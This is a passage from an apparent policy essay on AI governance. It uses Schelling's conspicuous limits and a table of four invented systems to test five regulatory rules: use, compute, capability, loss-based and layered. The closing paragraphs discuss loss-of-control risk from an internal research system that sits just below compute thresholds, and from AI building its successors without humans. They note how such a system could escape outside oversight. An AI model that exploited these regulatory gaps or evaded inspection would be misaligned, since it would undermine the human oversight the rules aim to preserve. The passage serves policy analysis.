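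If one side passes a limit that is only a point on a scale, the other also cannot tell where it will stop next. Schelling applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. The smallest might do less damage than a heavy conventional bombardment, yet everyone recognises the first use of any nuclear weapon as a break with the past. A limit on explosive power would have followed the damage more closely but would probably have been easier to erode.

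Most AI limits are points on a scale. A round number such as 10^26 FLOP is a little easier to agree on than 0.83 × 10^26, and several American rules have used it, but nothing happens to a model when its training passes that point. Automated research once had an obvious limit, not using AI for it at all, but developers passed it long ago. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

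The next obvious limit is that no AI system may build its successor without people. This is easy to state and remember, but it lies at the far end of Amodei's range, and a company could comply by having an engineer sign a form without understanding it. Violations would also be harder to detect than the use of poison gas, which causes casualties the other side can see. Violations of the promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would be just as hard to detect, but neither government wants to break that promise.

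A limit is also harder to keep conspicuous if it changes every year. Negotiators could deal with this by fixing the rule and letting experts change the details. The rule "No laboratory uses a new frontier model for research until outsiders have tested it" could stay the same for a decade, while experts updated a technical annex defining which models counted as frontier and which tests were required. If a government dropped the rule, everyone could recognise it, even if most arguments were about the annex.

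### Four systems under five rules

Four invented systems show how differently the rules work. All the figures are assumptions.

One example is a drone-targeting model trained with 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which selects and attacks vehicles by itself. Another is a commercial assistant trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has a pretraining loss of 0.76, can build cyberattacks on well-defended systems, and plans supplies for an army.

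The third is an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens and then on 10 billion tokens of the assistant's answers, for a total of about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The base version has a loss of 0.86, but the finished model has learned to build similar attacks. The fourth is a system that a company uses only internally, with thousands of copies doing most of the company's AI research. Its training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and its loss is 0.75.

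The use rule requires a person to approve every attack on a military target. The compute rule bans training above 10^26 FLOP. The capability rule restricts models that can attack well-defended systems unaided or replace most of a laboratory's researchers. The loss rule bans any model with a loss below 0.70 on a text that all developers share. Under the layered rule, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must be tested before any use, including internal use. If the test finds dangerous cyber skills, the model needs safeguards. If it finds that the model can automate research, the model needs a 90-day wait and embedded evaluators.

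| | Use | Compute | Capability | Loss | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone-targeting model** | Caught | Missed | Missed | Doesn't apply | Missed |
| **Commercial assistant** | Permitted for supplies | Caught | Caught | Missed | Tested, then sold with safeguards |
| **Distilled open-weight model** | Missed | Missed | Caught if tested before release | Missed | Missed |
| **Internal research system** | Missed | Missed | Caught if inspectors have access | Missed | Tested, then made to wait |

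The compute rule stops only the assistant, which has paying customers and a developer who can add safeguards. The loss rule doesn't stop any system yet, and if negotiators raised its limit to 0.77, it would stop the assistant and the research system but still miss the distilled model, which gained its most dangerous skill after pretraining.

Only the use rule covers the drone. The gap this leaves in the other rules is tolerable in an agreement on shared risks, and states that wanted to restrict the drone could do so in a separate treaty.

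The distilled model is a more serious omission. It falls below the layered rule's trigger by a factor of almost four but can do much of the same damage as the assistant. Regulators could close the gap by testing every model trained on a tested model's answers, but they would depend on the developer to admit where the answers came from. Regulators cannot get the parameters back under any of the five rules once the developer has published them.

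The internal research system is the most important case for loss of control. Its developer kept it 10% below the compute limit, perhaps on purpose, and no customer has used it. From outside, its data centre looks much like one that serves customers. The capability rule and the layered rule both cover the system, but only if someone inside the laboratory can test it before it goes into use and report what it does afterwards.
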